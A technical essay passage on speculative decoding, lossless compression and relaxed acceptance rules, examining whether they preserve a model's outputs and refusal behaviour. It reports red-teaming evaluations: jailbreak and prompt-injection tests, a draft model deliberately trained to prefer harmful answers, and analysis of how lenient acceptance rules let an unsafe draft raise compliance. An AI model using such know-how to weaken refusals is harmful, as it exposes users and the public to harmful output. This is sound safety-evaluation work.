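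Operators can learn more from the measurement by recording it separately for prompts that a filter flags as potentially harmful and for the opening tokens of each response. The first five tokens of a 200-token response are only 2.5% of its positions, so a large change there can have little effect on the overall average. But the record for flagged prompts covers only the harmful prompts that users have sent and the filter has caught.

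The measurement also covers only contexts that the original model's distribution produces, because the original corrects the text during generation. Served alone, the compressed model would continue from its own mistakes. In QSpec, for example, both models are quantized. On the school math problems, the verifier accepted 92% of the drafted tokens, but the drafting mode alone solved only 54.7% of the problems, compared with the verifier's 73.4%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a few wrong tokens can make all the later steps of a solution go wrong.

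A high acceptance rate also does not usefully limit how differently the compressed model would behave alone, because the distances between the two models at each position can add up over a response. If each token had an independent 95% chance of being accepted, only about one 200-token response in 28,500 would need no correction.

### Compressing the weights without changing them

An operator can also shrink a model without altering any weight, much as a zip file shrinks a document. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's rough size), and seven for the remaining digits. In a trained model, the exponents cluster around a few values. Giving shorter codes to the common exponents can cut the average storage per weight from 16 bits to roughly 11, which shrinks a 140-gigabyte model to about 96 gigabytes.

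The software restores the exact weights just before each layer uses them, so the model computes with the same numbers and its output distribution doesn't change. This requires neither a second model nor a random test. Anyone who has the original file can check this by decompressing the smaller file and comparing the two bit by bit. A model compressed this way can also be the target in speculative decoding, and the output still follows the original model's distribution.

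The savings are modest because the remaining digits of the weights look almost random, so a lossless code can remove little. Lossless compression can't come close to 4 bits per weight, and restoring the weights takes some computation on every pass. On the laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory, a 7-billion-parameter model would shrink from 14 gigabytes to just under 10, leaving more room for a draft model and the caches. The 70-billion-parameter model would still be more than five times the size of the laptop's memory.

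## Whether real implementations keep the guarantee

The theorem guarantees an unchanged distribution in exact arithmetic, but chips round almost every number they compute. With greedy decoding, the theorem implies that the output should be identical to the target model's own text, but in real systems it often differs. The differences measured so far look like rounding noise, which also makes two ordinary runs of the same model differ. Software errors are a more serious threat because they could let the draft model influence the output, and common tests would miss some of them.

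### How rounding changes a token

BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still leaves 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Longer formats also give results that depend on the order of addition, but the differences are smaller. Chips usually keep running totals in a longer format, which reduces the error, but they round again when they store the result.

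A language model computes each number in each layer by adding up thousands of products. To do this quickly, the software splits the sum into pieces, adds them in parallel and combines the partial totals. The fastest split depends on how many positions the pass covers. Ordinary decoding scores one new position per pass and speculative decoding scores several, so the two can add the same products in a different order and get slightly different results for the same token in the same context.

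*Lossless but Not Free* measured the effect on a laptop's graphics processor with a quantized model. Scoring the last five tokens of a text together, instead of one at a time, shifted the model's logits by up to about 0.1. (A logit is a token's raw score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit.) The test used no draft model or acceptance step.

A logit shift of 0.1 doesn't affect greedy decoding when the top two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 5%, because their logits are 2.9 apart. The same shift can reverse their order when the probabilities are 40.2% and 39.8%, because the logits are then only 0.01 apart. In the cases where *Lossless but Not Free* reports a change in the top token, the two leading probabilities differed by 0.002 to 0.006.

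Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Vision Is Not Overhead* for their own system, which drafts text for models that read images. Greedy speculative decoding reproduces the target's text exactly if, at every position, the top logit leads the next one by more than rounding can change that lead. A mismatch can start only where the top two logits are nearly tied, but one changed token can change the rest of the response, because the model computes every later token from different text.

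### How often the text changes

To find out how common this is, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, tested Orthrus, a system in which a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters checks drafts from a component attached to it. They gave it 1,190 prompts from 12 kinds of task, used greedy decoding, and compared each response of up to 128 tokens with what the Qwen3 model wrote alone. A response matched only if every token was the same. They repeated the comparison in three number formats:

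| Format | Significant binary digits | Matches, all prompts | English poetry | English grammar correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 45% | 11% | 88% |
| FP16 | 11 | 87% | 71% | 99% |
| FP32 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A mistake in the acceptance logic would probably have caused mismatches in FP32 too, so the mismatches in the 16-bit formats point to rounding. The team also trained a second version of Orthrus itself, and its match rates were almost the same, at 43%, 87% and 100%.

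If every response had 128 tokens and each token were equally likely to change, the 45% match rate for BF16 would mean about one change per 160 tokens, and the FP16 result would mean about one per 920. Many chat responses are longer than 128 tokens. At the BF16 rate, only about 4% of 500-token responses would match.

The risk varies, as the difference between poetry and grammar correction shows. In BF16, responses that diverged had an average perplexity of 1.28 under the original model, against 1.11 for those that didn't, so the model had been less sure of its choices. The link remained after Koziev and colleagues controlled for response length and task type. Rounding should therefore seldom affect a confident refusal, but it could decide the outcome on prompts where the model is almost evenly split between refusing and complying.

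The changed text was not systematically worse. In one example, "create damage" became "cause damage" and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. On school math problems in BF16, the model alone scored 40.0% and the released version of Orthrus scored 42.4%. In FP16, the scores were 42.6% and 42.3%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so none of these differences is significant. Switching the model alone from BF16 to FP16 changed its score about as much as adding speculation did in BF16.

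Koziev and colleagues tested one small model on short responses, and none of their tasks measured safety. They point out that differences might spread through long chains of reasoning or change which tool an agent uses. One different token in a command could have more serious consequences than one different word in an essay.

In FP32, Lee and colleagues' speculative system matched greedy decoding on all 60 prompts they checked. In BF16, the target model's greedy output sometimes changed between runs, even without a draft model. The speculative system matched the first ordinary run at least as often as a second ordinary run did. Busy servers can have the same problem because the number of requests in a batch keeps changing, which may change the order of floating-point additions.

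Match rates vary widely between studies. In *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared greedy text on 100 prompts in BF16 and found matches of 96%, 96% and 90% for three models with fewer than a billion parameters. They attribute the mismatches to near-ties, but unlike Koziev and colleagues, they report no FP32 run to confirm this. The studies used different models and texts, so the higher match rates don't show that Borobia and colleagues' system is more faithful.

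### Why identical text is too strict a test and accuracy too lax

If a model can't reproduce its own text, even a system that is as faithful as the hardware allows will fail a test that requires identical text. Benchmark accuracy is too lenient a test, because a system can change many tokens without changing its score much.

In *SpecPilot* (2026), Li, Chai and colleagues had AI coding agents rewrite the software for speculative decoding. The rewritten software ran up to 10.87 times as fast as ordinary decoding, compared with 4.46 times for the released software on the same model and chip. An agent rewarded for speed might adopt a shortcut that changes the output, so the team checked every new version with a method they call token forcing.

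The method feeds text written by the modified system through the target model on the released software, with the last layer computed in FP32. At each position, it records whether this reference run ranks the text's token first and, if not, the margin, which is the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. The reference run scores each token given the preceding text as the modified system wrote it, so an early change doesn't count against later tokens.

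Even the released speculative software picks a different token from the reference run 0.72% of the time, almost always at a near-tie. When its text first departed from that of ordinary decoding, the margin was never more than 0.232 nats, which means that the reference run considered the other token at most 1.26 times as probable. The team therefore rejects a modified system in two cases:

- its mismatch rate exceeds that of the released software by more than 0.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence; or
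- it has significantly more unexplained mismatches with a large margin, which with a near-tie threshold of 0.25 nats means more than 0.5 nats.

A margin of 0.5 nats means that the reference run's top token is 1.65 times as probable as the token in the text. Rounding seldom produces a gap that wide, but a change to the model can. For example, when the team read only 8 bits of each weight, the top token differed from the one chosen with the exact weights at about 1.7% of positions. A low-precision check of this kind can pick a different token even when the top two probabilities are far apart.

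To test the method, Li and colleagues built a fault into two of their systems. After 2,048 tokens, the software added 2 to the logits of every seventh token in the vocabulary, which made those tokens 7.4 times as probable relative to the others. The agents' own tests stopped at 2,048 tokens and so would have missed the fault. On longer outputs, the accuracy of the faulty 27-billion-parameter system fell by 1.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.3). The change for the sound system was −0.3 points (−1.6 to +0.7), so measuring accuracy could not distinguish the two systems. Token forcing accepted the sound versions of both models, with mismatch rates of 0.73% and 0.52%, and rejected the faulty ones, with rates of 2.0% and 2.4%.

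This is good evidence that the method can find a fault that affects many tokens. A fault that affected only refusals would be harder to find, because the test requests came from benchmarks of math, programming and general chat. The limit on the mismatch rate would also be too loose for safety on its own. An extra 0.5% of mismatched tokens averages one per 200-token response, and that token could be the first word of a refusal. To use token forcing as evidence of safety, a developer would need to count mismatches separately for harmful prompts and for opening tokens, as with acceptance rates.

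### Errors in the software

Rounding slightly changes the output distribution, but a programming error can break the correction step. *Lossless but Not Free* describes several errors that its program had to avoid.

The software has to pair each drafted token with the distribution computed from the text before it. *Lossless but Not Free* calls a one-position misalignment the classic mistake in speculative decoders. Serving programs may also return probabilities for only the last position or the few most probable tokens. The software can't compute the residual distribution from the probabilities of those few tokens alone.

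The two models also have to number their tokens in the same way. TinyLlama and Llama 3.1 don't, since TinyLlama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has 128,256, so the same number can stand for different text. Even models from one family may pad their output layers to different lengths.

Simulations can reveal such errors. Besides the simulation with fixed probability tables, *Lossless but Not Free* reports a test that ran the acceptance step 50,000 times on each of four pairs of distributions over 30 tokens. The p-values for the difference between the outputs and the target distribution ranged from 0.23 to 0.98, so the test showed no sign of an error.

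The program then used real models to generate about 9,200 tokens at temperature 1 with speculative decoding and as many with the target alone. A chi-squared test on how often each token appeared gave a p-value of 0.976. This shows that the two methods used common tokens about equally often. It is weak evidence about rare tokens, because a token with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would appear only about once in each sample, and the test pools such tokens into larger groups. The test also ignores token order, which can determine whether a response is harmful.

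Testing the arithmetic and the sampling separately would be more informative. Researchers can use token forcing, or directly compare the target model's probabilities at each position, to measure how much the arithmetic differs from that of ordinary decoding. They can then use known distributions to test whether the acceptance and replacement steps are correct. Neither test requires them to observe a rare harmful response.

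### Making the results repeatable

Computing in FP32 removed every mismatch in the tests by Koziev and Lee and their colleagues. But the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would then take up 280 gigabytes instead of 140, and reading them would take twice as long. That would cancel much of the speedup from speculative decoding.

The alternative is to keep a 16-bit format and fix the order of the additions. A routine is batch-invariant if its result for a position doesn't depend on how many other positions are in the pass. *Lossless but Not Free* found that its software had this property in FP32 on the laptop's main processor but not on the graphics processor. It therefore ran its greedy comparison with real models on the main processor, and the text matched on all five prompts, for up to 200 tokens. A batch-invariant routine may be slower because the software can no longer choose the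 fastest way to split each sum.

Batch invariance is stricter than repeatability. The main multiplication routine in SpecPilot combines its partial sums in a fixed order, so repeating a pass gives the same result. But a repeatable routine can still give different results for passes of different sizes, and speculative decoding changes the size of the pass.

*LLM-42* (Gond and colleagues, 2026), which Kadadekar cites as work on reproducibility, aims to make inference deterministic through verified speculation. In principle, software can generate tokens with whichever order of additions is fastest, recompute them in one fixed order, and replace any that differ. Speculative decoding follows the same pattern of proposing and correcting, but here the proposals come from faster arithmetic instead of a smaller model.

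With batch-invariant arithmetic, speculative and ordinary greedy decoding should produce identical text, so any difference indicates an error. Anyone who has the model and the same software can check for one by running both methods. Sampled texts would still differ, because the two methods use their random numbers differently. Daliri and colleagues proposed sharing random numbers between the draft and target models, which removes this difference. Combining their scheme with batch-invariant arithmetic would make sampled text reproducible token by token, whichever draft model the operator used.

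#### A compressed layer with an exact answer

For one part of the model, Li and colleagues combine quantization with a proof that greedy decoding still picks the same token. The last layer computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying a row of weights w by the model's internal state h. Their software first does this with an 8-bit copy of the weights, ŵ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error in each logit:

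|w · h − ŵ · h| ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖ · ‖h‖

The software can compute the first factor on the right in advance and the second during the pass. It then discards every token whose logit can't be the highest even if the error is as large as the inequality allows. It recomputes the remaining logits with the original weights and picks the highest. If too many tokens remain, it runs the whole original layer. On an H100, this reduced the layer's time from 878 to 482 microseconds.

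The 8-bit copy therefore saves work without determining the answer. The method depends on an error bound tight enough to exclude most tokens and on greedy decoding, which needs only the top token. Such a tight bound would be much harder to achieve for a whole network because errors pass from layer to layer, and sampling would also need the other tokens' probabilities.

### A safety experiment with a harmful draft model

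None of these tests measured whether a system refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar surveyed the main papers and serving programs and found no published comparison of a model's safety scores with and without ordinary speculative decoding. The study provides one for greedy decoding.

The core experiment paired three target models with smaller draft models: Llama 3.2 3B with a 1-billion-parameter draft, Qwen2.5 3B with a 1.5-billion-parameter draft, and Qwen2.5 1.5B with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft. Each target answered 953 prompts in vLLM, both alone and with its draft. Of these prompts, 468 tested safety: 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions about social bias and 50 about common falsehoods. The other 485 tested knowledge and reasoning. Fixed text-matching rules scored the responses, and an AI judge also scored the responses from the core experiment as a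 cross-check.

With the standard acceptance rule, 2,592 of the 2,859 responses (90.7%) were byte-for-byte identical to those of the target alone. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to FP16 rounding. Each target refused the same share of AdvBench requests with and without speculation (79%, 97% and 98%). A looser acceptance rule also made no significant difference. This is expected with greedy decoding, because Kadadekar notes that both rules then come close to requiring the target's top token.

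Only ten of the 267 changed responses received a different safety label, or 0.7% of the 1,404 safety comparisons. This is more informative than the equal refusal rates, because a safety rate can't change by more than the share of labels that change. If the comparisons were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on that share would be about 1.3%. On similar prompts, turning on greedy speculation in these systems should change a safety rate by little more than one percentage point, though it could still cause rare failures.

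#### Training the draft to prefer harmful answers

Kadadekar then made the draft model as unsafe as possible. Kadadekar took 12,800 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one, reversed the marks, and trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama draft to prefer the rejected responses. On its own, this model refused 2% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 93% for the normal draft.

With this model as the draft and the 3-billion-parameter target unchanged, all 4,006 outputs were byte-identical to those produced with the normal draft. A draft model quantized to 4 bits also gave identical outputs. The theorem predicts both results. They are useful as a test of vLLM, because an error that let drafted tokens through unchecked would probably have increased compliance.

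The match was perfect even though about 9% of the core responses had differed from those of the target alone. This is probably because the two speculative systems used the same draft length. The target then scored the same number of positions in each pass, and the software could add numbers in the same order.

The outputs would also have matched perfectly if the software had failed to load the harmful draft and used the normal one again. An acceptance rate would help rule this out, because the target should reject more tokens from a draft that complies where the target refuses. Kadadekar reports identical text for the harmful draft but not its acceptance rate.

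#### How much the experiment shows

Changing the number format altered the text more than speculation did. When Kadadekar switched from FP16 to BF16, only 36% to 53% of the outputs stayed identical, depending on the model pair. (The abstract gives these figures as the share that changed, but the results for each pair show they are the share that stayed the same.) None of the 600 changed responses that Kadadekar inspected had switched between refusal and compliance. Some safety scores shifted slightly, by up to 2.7 points on the jailbreak prompts.

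The study claims that safety rates are equivalent to within 3 percentage points, but it had only enough data for each pair of models to detect differences of 7.4 to 8.3 points. It counts the 2.7-point change as passing the 3-point test, although sampling error with 120 jailbreak prompts is too large to establish that the true difference is below 3 points. The byte-for-byte comparison is stronger evidence than this statistical test.

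Kadadekar also requires a standard measure of the difference between two rates to stay below 0.1, and acknowledges choosing this cutoff after seeing the data. The observed differences pass both this cutoff and the more usual one of 0.2, so the late choice doesn't affect the conclusion.

The experiments provide less evidence than their sample counts suggest. The core experiment has 16,783 samples, but 4,765 of them come from models running alone, and the rest repeat the same 953 prompts or a subset of them with different settings. Half of the 48,072 additional samples repeat the core runs with new random seeds. Greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers, so these runs could reveal little except instability in the software.

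One independent researcher ran the experiment on one version of vLLM, and the target models in the matched comparisons had at most 3 billion parameters. The two Qwen targets refused nearly every AdvBench request, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. The experiment did not test long conversations, agents, or temperatures above zero.

### What remains untested when the system samples

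At a nonzero temperature, rounding has a smaller effect on each token. If two tokens have equal logits and rounding raises one by 0.1, greedy decoding always picks that token, while at temperature 1 the probabilities only change from 50/50 to about 52.5/47.5.

If rounding changes every logit by at most δ, no token's probability at temperature T changes by more than a factor of e^(2δ/T). With δ = 0.1, that factor is 1.22 at temperature 1 and 1.49 at temperature 0.5. The factors multiply over a response, so after 200 tokens the bound is far too large to be useful. But the change would reach the bound only if the rounding errors favored the same kind of response at every position.

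Arithmetic errors seem unlikely to shift compliance consistently, because they depend on the context and on how the software splits each sum. In quantization, by contrast, the rounded weights are the same for every prompt. In Kaya's tests, real quantization errors shifted compliance consistently, but random ones did not. Arithmetic noise therefore plausibly has little effect on safety, though this evidence is indirect because Kaya's random errors were in the weights.

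Programming errors are a greater concern, because greedy tests can't detect some of the most dangerous ones. Misreported draft probabilities or reused random numbers can make a sampling system accept harmful tokens far too often. With greedy decoding, neither error matters as long as the software compares each drafted token with the target's top choice. The replacement rule described for QSpec is likewise correct under greedy decoding but would be wrong under sampling. Kadadekar's 4,006 identical outputs therefore provide no evidence about how vLLM handles these steps at temperature 1.

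Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 would be a demanding test, because a draft that almost always complies would make any leak easier to see. If the target alone refuses 79% of requests, detecting a change of 3 percentage points with 80% power would take about 2,900 independent responses from each system, and a change of 1 point would take about 26,000. Models of this size can generate that many responses with little compute. Comparing the draft's proposals with its reported probabilities would also help find errors too small to show up in refusal rates.

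The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the theorem does. With greedy decoding, speculative systems reproduce the target model's text except for differences caused by rounding, and in one study of small models these differences rarely changed a safety label. With sampling, the argument that safety is unchanged relies on the proof and on general tests of the sampling code, not on a direct comparison of harmful responses.

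## Acceptance rules that change the output distribution

In the three-token example, no lossless rule can keep more than 70% of the drafted tokens. Many rejected tokens would have been harmless, such as "begin" where the target model gives "start" a slightly higher probability. A lossless rule may still reject "begin" and discard everything drafted after it. Developers who want more speed therefore relax the rule to keep more drafted tokens, and the output no longer follows the target model's distribution. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used serving programs, vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, support relaxed acceptance.

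The risk depends on which tokens a rule lets through. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the output distribution for the main kinds of rule. Applied to the three-token example, they give these results:

| Rule | Refuse | Comply | Hedge | Drafts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact acceptance step | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 70% |
| Interpolation, weight 0.8 on the target | 0.84 | 0.076 | 0.084 | 76% |
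| Lenience of 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 74% |
| Learned judge that approves only "hedge" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 72% |
| Learned judge that approves "hedge" and "comply" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Allowed set, min-p cutoff of 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100% |

### Interpolation

An interpolation rule replaces p in the acceptance step with a weighted average of the two models' distributions:

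r(x) = λ · p(x) + (1 − λ) · q(x)

The software keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, r(x)/q(x)) and draws replacements from the residual distribution of r. The original proof applies with r in place of p, so the output follows r exactly. With λ = 0.8, "comply" has probability 0.8 · 0.02 + 0.2 · 0.30 = 0.076.

The distance between r and q is λ times the distance between p and q, so the acceptance rate rises from 0.70 to 1 − 0.8 · 0.30 = 0.76. If that rate held at every position of a five-token draft, each round would yield 14% more tokens. But compliance also becomes 3.8 times as frequent.

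Methods in this family differ in how they set the weight. CoS uses a fixed weight, while DIVERSED predicts it at each position from the internal states of both models. Fuzzy speculative decoding puts all the weight on one model or the other. It accepts whatever the draft model proposes if the two distributions are closer than a threshold, and otherwise samples from the target. With a threshold of 0.35 on total variation distance, it would output "comply" 30% of the time in the example.

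For a single token, the mixed probability always lies between those of the two models, but the probability of a whole response can fall outside that range. Suppose the target model agrees to a harmful request 2% of the time and then always gives instructions that work. The draft model agrees 30% of the time, but its instructions work in only 10% of those cases. Alone, the two models produce working instructions 2% and 3% of the time. If we treat everything after the agreement as a single step, a mixture with 20% weight on the draft agrees 7.6% of the time and then gives working instructions 82% of the time, or 6.2% overall. This is more than twice the rate of either model, because the draft makes agreement more likely and the target then makes the instructions likely to work.

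*VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a third distribution, from a verifier that uses less compute because it skips some of the target model's layers. This verifier can replace tokens where the draft is close but not fully reliable, and the full model handles only the hardest cases. The method ran 10% to 20% faster than strong speculative systems on summarization, translation, reasoning, question answering and coding. However, a pruned version of the target generates part of the text, and none of these tasks tests whether skipping layers changes what the model refuses.

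### Lenience

Lenience, which Leviathan and colleagues proposed in their original paper, makes the test easier by a fixed factor. The software keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/(ℓ · q(x))), where ℓ is between 0 and 1, and draws replacements from the usual residual distribution. The probability of each token in the output depends on how much the draft model overrates it:

- if q(x) is more than p(x)/ℓ, the output probability is p(x)/ℓ;
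- if q(x) is between p(x) and p(x)/ℓ, the output probability is q(x); and
- if q(x) is less than p(x), the output probability lies between the two.

With ℓ = 0.5, the cap applies to "comply" and sets its probability to 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. No token can become more than 1/ℓ times as probable as it is under the target model, and this limit could be the basis for a ratio bound.

LossySD, one of the rules that Zhang and colleagues tested, has no such limit because it adds a constant ε to the acceptance probability instead of dividing by ℓ. If the target gives "comply" a probability of only 0.0001 and the draft gives it 0.30, then with ε = 0.1 the system outputs "comply" about 3% of the time, 300 times as often as the target. With a lenience of 0.5, it would do so 0.02% of the time. Test results for one rule therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other.

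### Learned judges

A judge is a small classifier that decides whether a token the exact rule would reject is good enough to keep. When the draft model gives a token more probability than the target model does, the token's output probability is q(x) if the judge approves it and p(x) if not. In the example, a judge that approves "hedge" but not "comply" leaves the probability of compliance at 2%, and one that approves both raises it to 30%.

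Judge Decoding trains the classifier on hand-selected examples, while AutoJudge creates its examples automatically. Where the draft and target models choose different tokens, AutoJudge inserts the draft's token, lets the target model finish the response, and checks whether the final answer stays the same. If it does, AutoJudge labels the token unimportant and trains the classifier to accept tokens like it.

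This procedure needs tasks whose answers a program can check. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* trained its judge on school math and programming problems, which provide no examples of the difference between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. If the judge wrongly approved "comply" in a fraction e of contexts like the example, the average compliance rate would be 0.02 + 0.28e, so keeping it below twice the target's rate would require e to be less than about 7%.

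### Allowed sets

Some rules accept any drafted token that belongs to a set of sufficiently probable tokens under the target model. Speculative cascades can define this set by a min-p cutoff, which admits every token with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. Medusa, a system that drafts with extra prediction heads on the target model, uses typical acceptance. Its threshold depends on the entropy H(p), a measure of how widely the target spreads its probability:

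p(x) ≥ min(ε, δ · e^(−H(p)))

The less certain the target model is, the lower the threshold can fall.

In the example, a min-p cutoff of 0.02 sets the threshold at 0.02 · 0.90 = 0.018. "Comply" has a probability of 0.02 under the target, so it just qualifies. The rule accepts any qualifying token, regardless of its probability under the target. All three tokens qualify, so the system outputs the draft model's distribution and complies 30% of the time, fifteen times as often as the target. If the target had given "comply" a probability of 0.017, the rule would have blocked it completely.

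An allowed set can therefore make a system safer or more dangerous than its target. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tested cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9, all of which would leave only "refuse" in the example's allowed set. But if a target refuses 90% of the time and complies 10%, a cutoff of 0.1 would allow both tokens. A draft model that always proposed "comply" would then make the system always comply.

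Zhang and colleagues instead describe speculative cascades as building a new distribution from the two models and applying the ordinary acceptance step to it, as interpolation does. The output then follows the new distribution exactly, but the developer ran the safety tests on the old one.

### Effects on task performance

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* compared the rules using an 8-bit Qwen2.5 target with 72 billion parameters and a draft model with 0.5 billion. Its benchmarks covered math (MATH), programming (MBPP+), multilingual knowledge (INCLUDE) and calls to software tools (BFCL). The table gives accuracy on three of them:

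| Rule and setting | Tokens per round, math | Math (%) | Programming (%) | Tool calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact acceptance step | 7.98 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 88.2 |
| Interpolation (CoS), 0.2 | 8.33 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| Interpolation (CoS), 0.8 | 10.14 | 46.0 | 54.1 | 43.7 |
| Lenience, 0.2 | 8.49 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 88.7 |
| Learned judge (AutoJudge), 0.2 | 9.22 | 85.8 | 76.2 | 84.5 |
| Learned judge (AutoJudge), 0.8 | 10.84 | 65.2 | 60.6 | 47.0 |

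The paper's formula uses the interpolation setting as the target model's weight, but accuracy falls as the setting rises, so in the experiments it seems to be the draft's weight. If so, the milder setting corresponds to the weight of 0.8 on the target in the three-token example. That setting lowered accuracy by 5 points in math and more than 17 in tool calls, and produced 4% more tokens per round on the math problems.

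Lenience did much better, and a further experiment on MBPP+ suggests that its cap is the reason. A version without the cap, which mixed the two distributions wherever the draft overrated a token, solved 50.3% to 66.1% of the problems. A version that interpolated up to the cap and limited the draft's excess above it solved 75.1% to 75.9%, about the same as the exact rule. But the cap also limits the gain, as the capped version produced at most 5.59 tokens per round, compared with about 5.4 for the exact rule.

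The judge's results depended heavily on its training data. Its mildest setting beat the exact rule by 9 points on math, which shows that a changed distribution can be better than the target's at a particular task. But when the training mixture changed from nine parts math to nine parts programming, average accuracy fell on every benchmark, including programming, where it dropped from 76.7% to 57.9%. A developer therefore can't assume that adding examples of refusal would produce a judge that handles refusals well.

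#### Comparing allowed sets with the right baseline

Discarding improbable tokens often improves accuracy by itself, so a rule based on an allowed set can look harmless when researchers compare it with the plain target model. The right comparison is with a target model that samples from the same set under the exact rule.

In this comparison, speculative cascades scored 0.38 points lower than the exact rule on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 6.67 points lower on AIME, a hard math competition. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* concludes that the loss grows with difficulty. The evidence is thin because a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 6.67 points is two problems if the test used one year's set once. On the four other benchmarks, with the 72-billion-parameter target model, the average gap ranged from 1.0 point in favor of the exact rule to 0.3 points in favor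 of cascades.

The losses were larger with EAGLE-3, a draft head that proposes a tree of its most probable tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, Medusa's typical acceptance scored 5 to 9 points below the matching baseline on all four benchmarks, while generating math solutions about 16% faster. On Qwen3-8B, typical acceptance scored above its baseline on two of the four benchmarks. Because EAGLE-3 picks its candidates deterministically, even a perfect draft would distort the output. If the target complied 51% of the time, the system would always comply, because the draft would always propose "comply" and the rule would accept it.

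Individual errors show how a draft model's tendencies affect the output. In one programming problem, the target's function correctly returned n if its search failed, but the version from speculative cascades returned 0, which the instructions ruled out. In a tool call that needed a formula in Python, the draft model's "x^2" replaced the target's "x**2". Both forms were plausible enough to be in the allowed set, but only "x**2" worked. This error occurred 14 times across settings and random seeds, always in the same direction.

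#### More accepted tokens, but not always more speed

Producing more tokens per round doesn't guarantee a faster system. With the 72-billion-parameter target, the strongest interpolation setting produced 27% more tokens per round on math than the exact rule, but the system generated 4.65 tokens per second instead of 4.67. A lenience of 0.4 did raise Llama 3.1 8B's speed on math, from 67 to 89 tokens per second, and accuracy stayed at about 74%.

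Relaxed rules can also make responses longer, as *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) found across several methods. If a rule raises tokens per second by 10% but lengthens responses by 15%, the user waits almost 5% longer. The exact rule can't cause this, because it keeps the distribution of response lengths the same.

### Effects on resistance to attacks

Accuracy on math and programming doesn't measure safety. Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed rules on 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model is asked to process), as well as on programming and school math. They paired Qwen3 8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a 1-billion-parameter draft model.

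They report how much of the target's advantage over the draft each system keeps:

retention = (system's score − draft's score) / (target's score − draft's score)

If the target resists 90% of attacks, the draft resists 40%, and the system resists 75%, retention is 70%. Averaged over the six rules and a range of settings for each, the results were:

| Models and rule | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Programming | School math |
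|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, exact | 101.9% | 91.5% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3, relaxed | 78.2% | 70.0% | 87.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3, exact | 90.9% | 98.3% | 93.3% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3, relaxed | 68.2% | 75.5% | 81.4% | 91.5% |

The exact rule should score 100% by the theorem, apart from chance and rounding, so its range of 91% to 102% indicates how noisy the measurements are. The difference between relaxed and exact acceptance is larger and more consistent. Relaxed acceptance lowered retention by 21 to 24 points on the two kinds of attack, compared with 6 to 12 on programming and math. These averages include very permissive settings, so they don't predict the loss in any particular deployment.

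Relaxing the acceptance rule looks even less worthwhile given the speed measurements. On school math, Qwen3 ran 1.81 times as fast as ordinary decoding with the exact rule and an average of 1.82 times as fast with the relaxed rules. On jailbreaks, the speedup rose from 1.05 with the exact rule to 1.54 with the relaxed rules. A likely reason is that the draft and target models disagree most about harmful requests, so the exact rule rejects many drafts there. Relaxed rules probably gain most of their extra speed by accepting drafts that the exact rule would have corrected.

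The mildest rule, MARS, accepts a draft token only if it is the target's top choice or a close second. With Qwen3, MARS kept 99% of the target's advantage on jailbreaks. Kadadekar's looser rule was similarly strict under greedy decoding and also made no significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the first few tokens, which set the direction of the response. Their method, SecureSD, therefore applies a stricter test to early tokens and a looser one to later tokens. They report that it reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 92.4% while keeping 99.8% of the speedup of existing relaxed methods.

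If a designer used the exact rule only for the first k tokens, those tokens would follow the target's distribution exactly. The system would then begin a refusal as often as the target does, provided that refusals start within those tokens. The guarantee would not cover a response that turned harmful after token k.

### Using a safer draft model

Relaxed rules reduce safety when the draft model is less safe than the target. If the draft is safer, the same kind of mixing can help. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to return to refusing even after a harmful start. They then used it both to draft tokens and to steer a larger model. The next token comes from a combination of the two models:

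combined score = p(x) + α · (q(x) − p(x))

Here p is the large model's probability distribution and q is the small model's. The software considers only some of the most probable tokens and rescales the scores if it samples.

A fixed α didn't work well. A high value made the system worse at math, and a low one left it open to attack. The method therefore starts in a mode meant for harmless requests, with α = 0.3 for Llama 2, and mainly considers tokens that both models rank highly. After every seven tokens, it computes the match ratio, the share of drafted tokens that agreed with the combined choice. A low ratio suggests that the large model is complying where the small one would refuse. The software then switches to a mode with α = 0.8 that considers the top tokens of either model. (The published pseudocode has the switch the wrong way round.)

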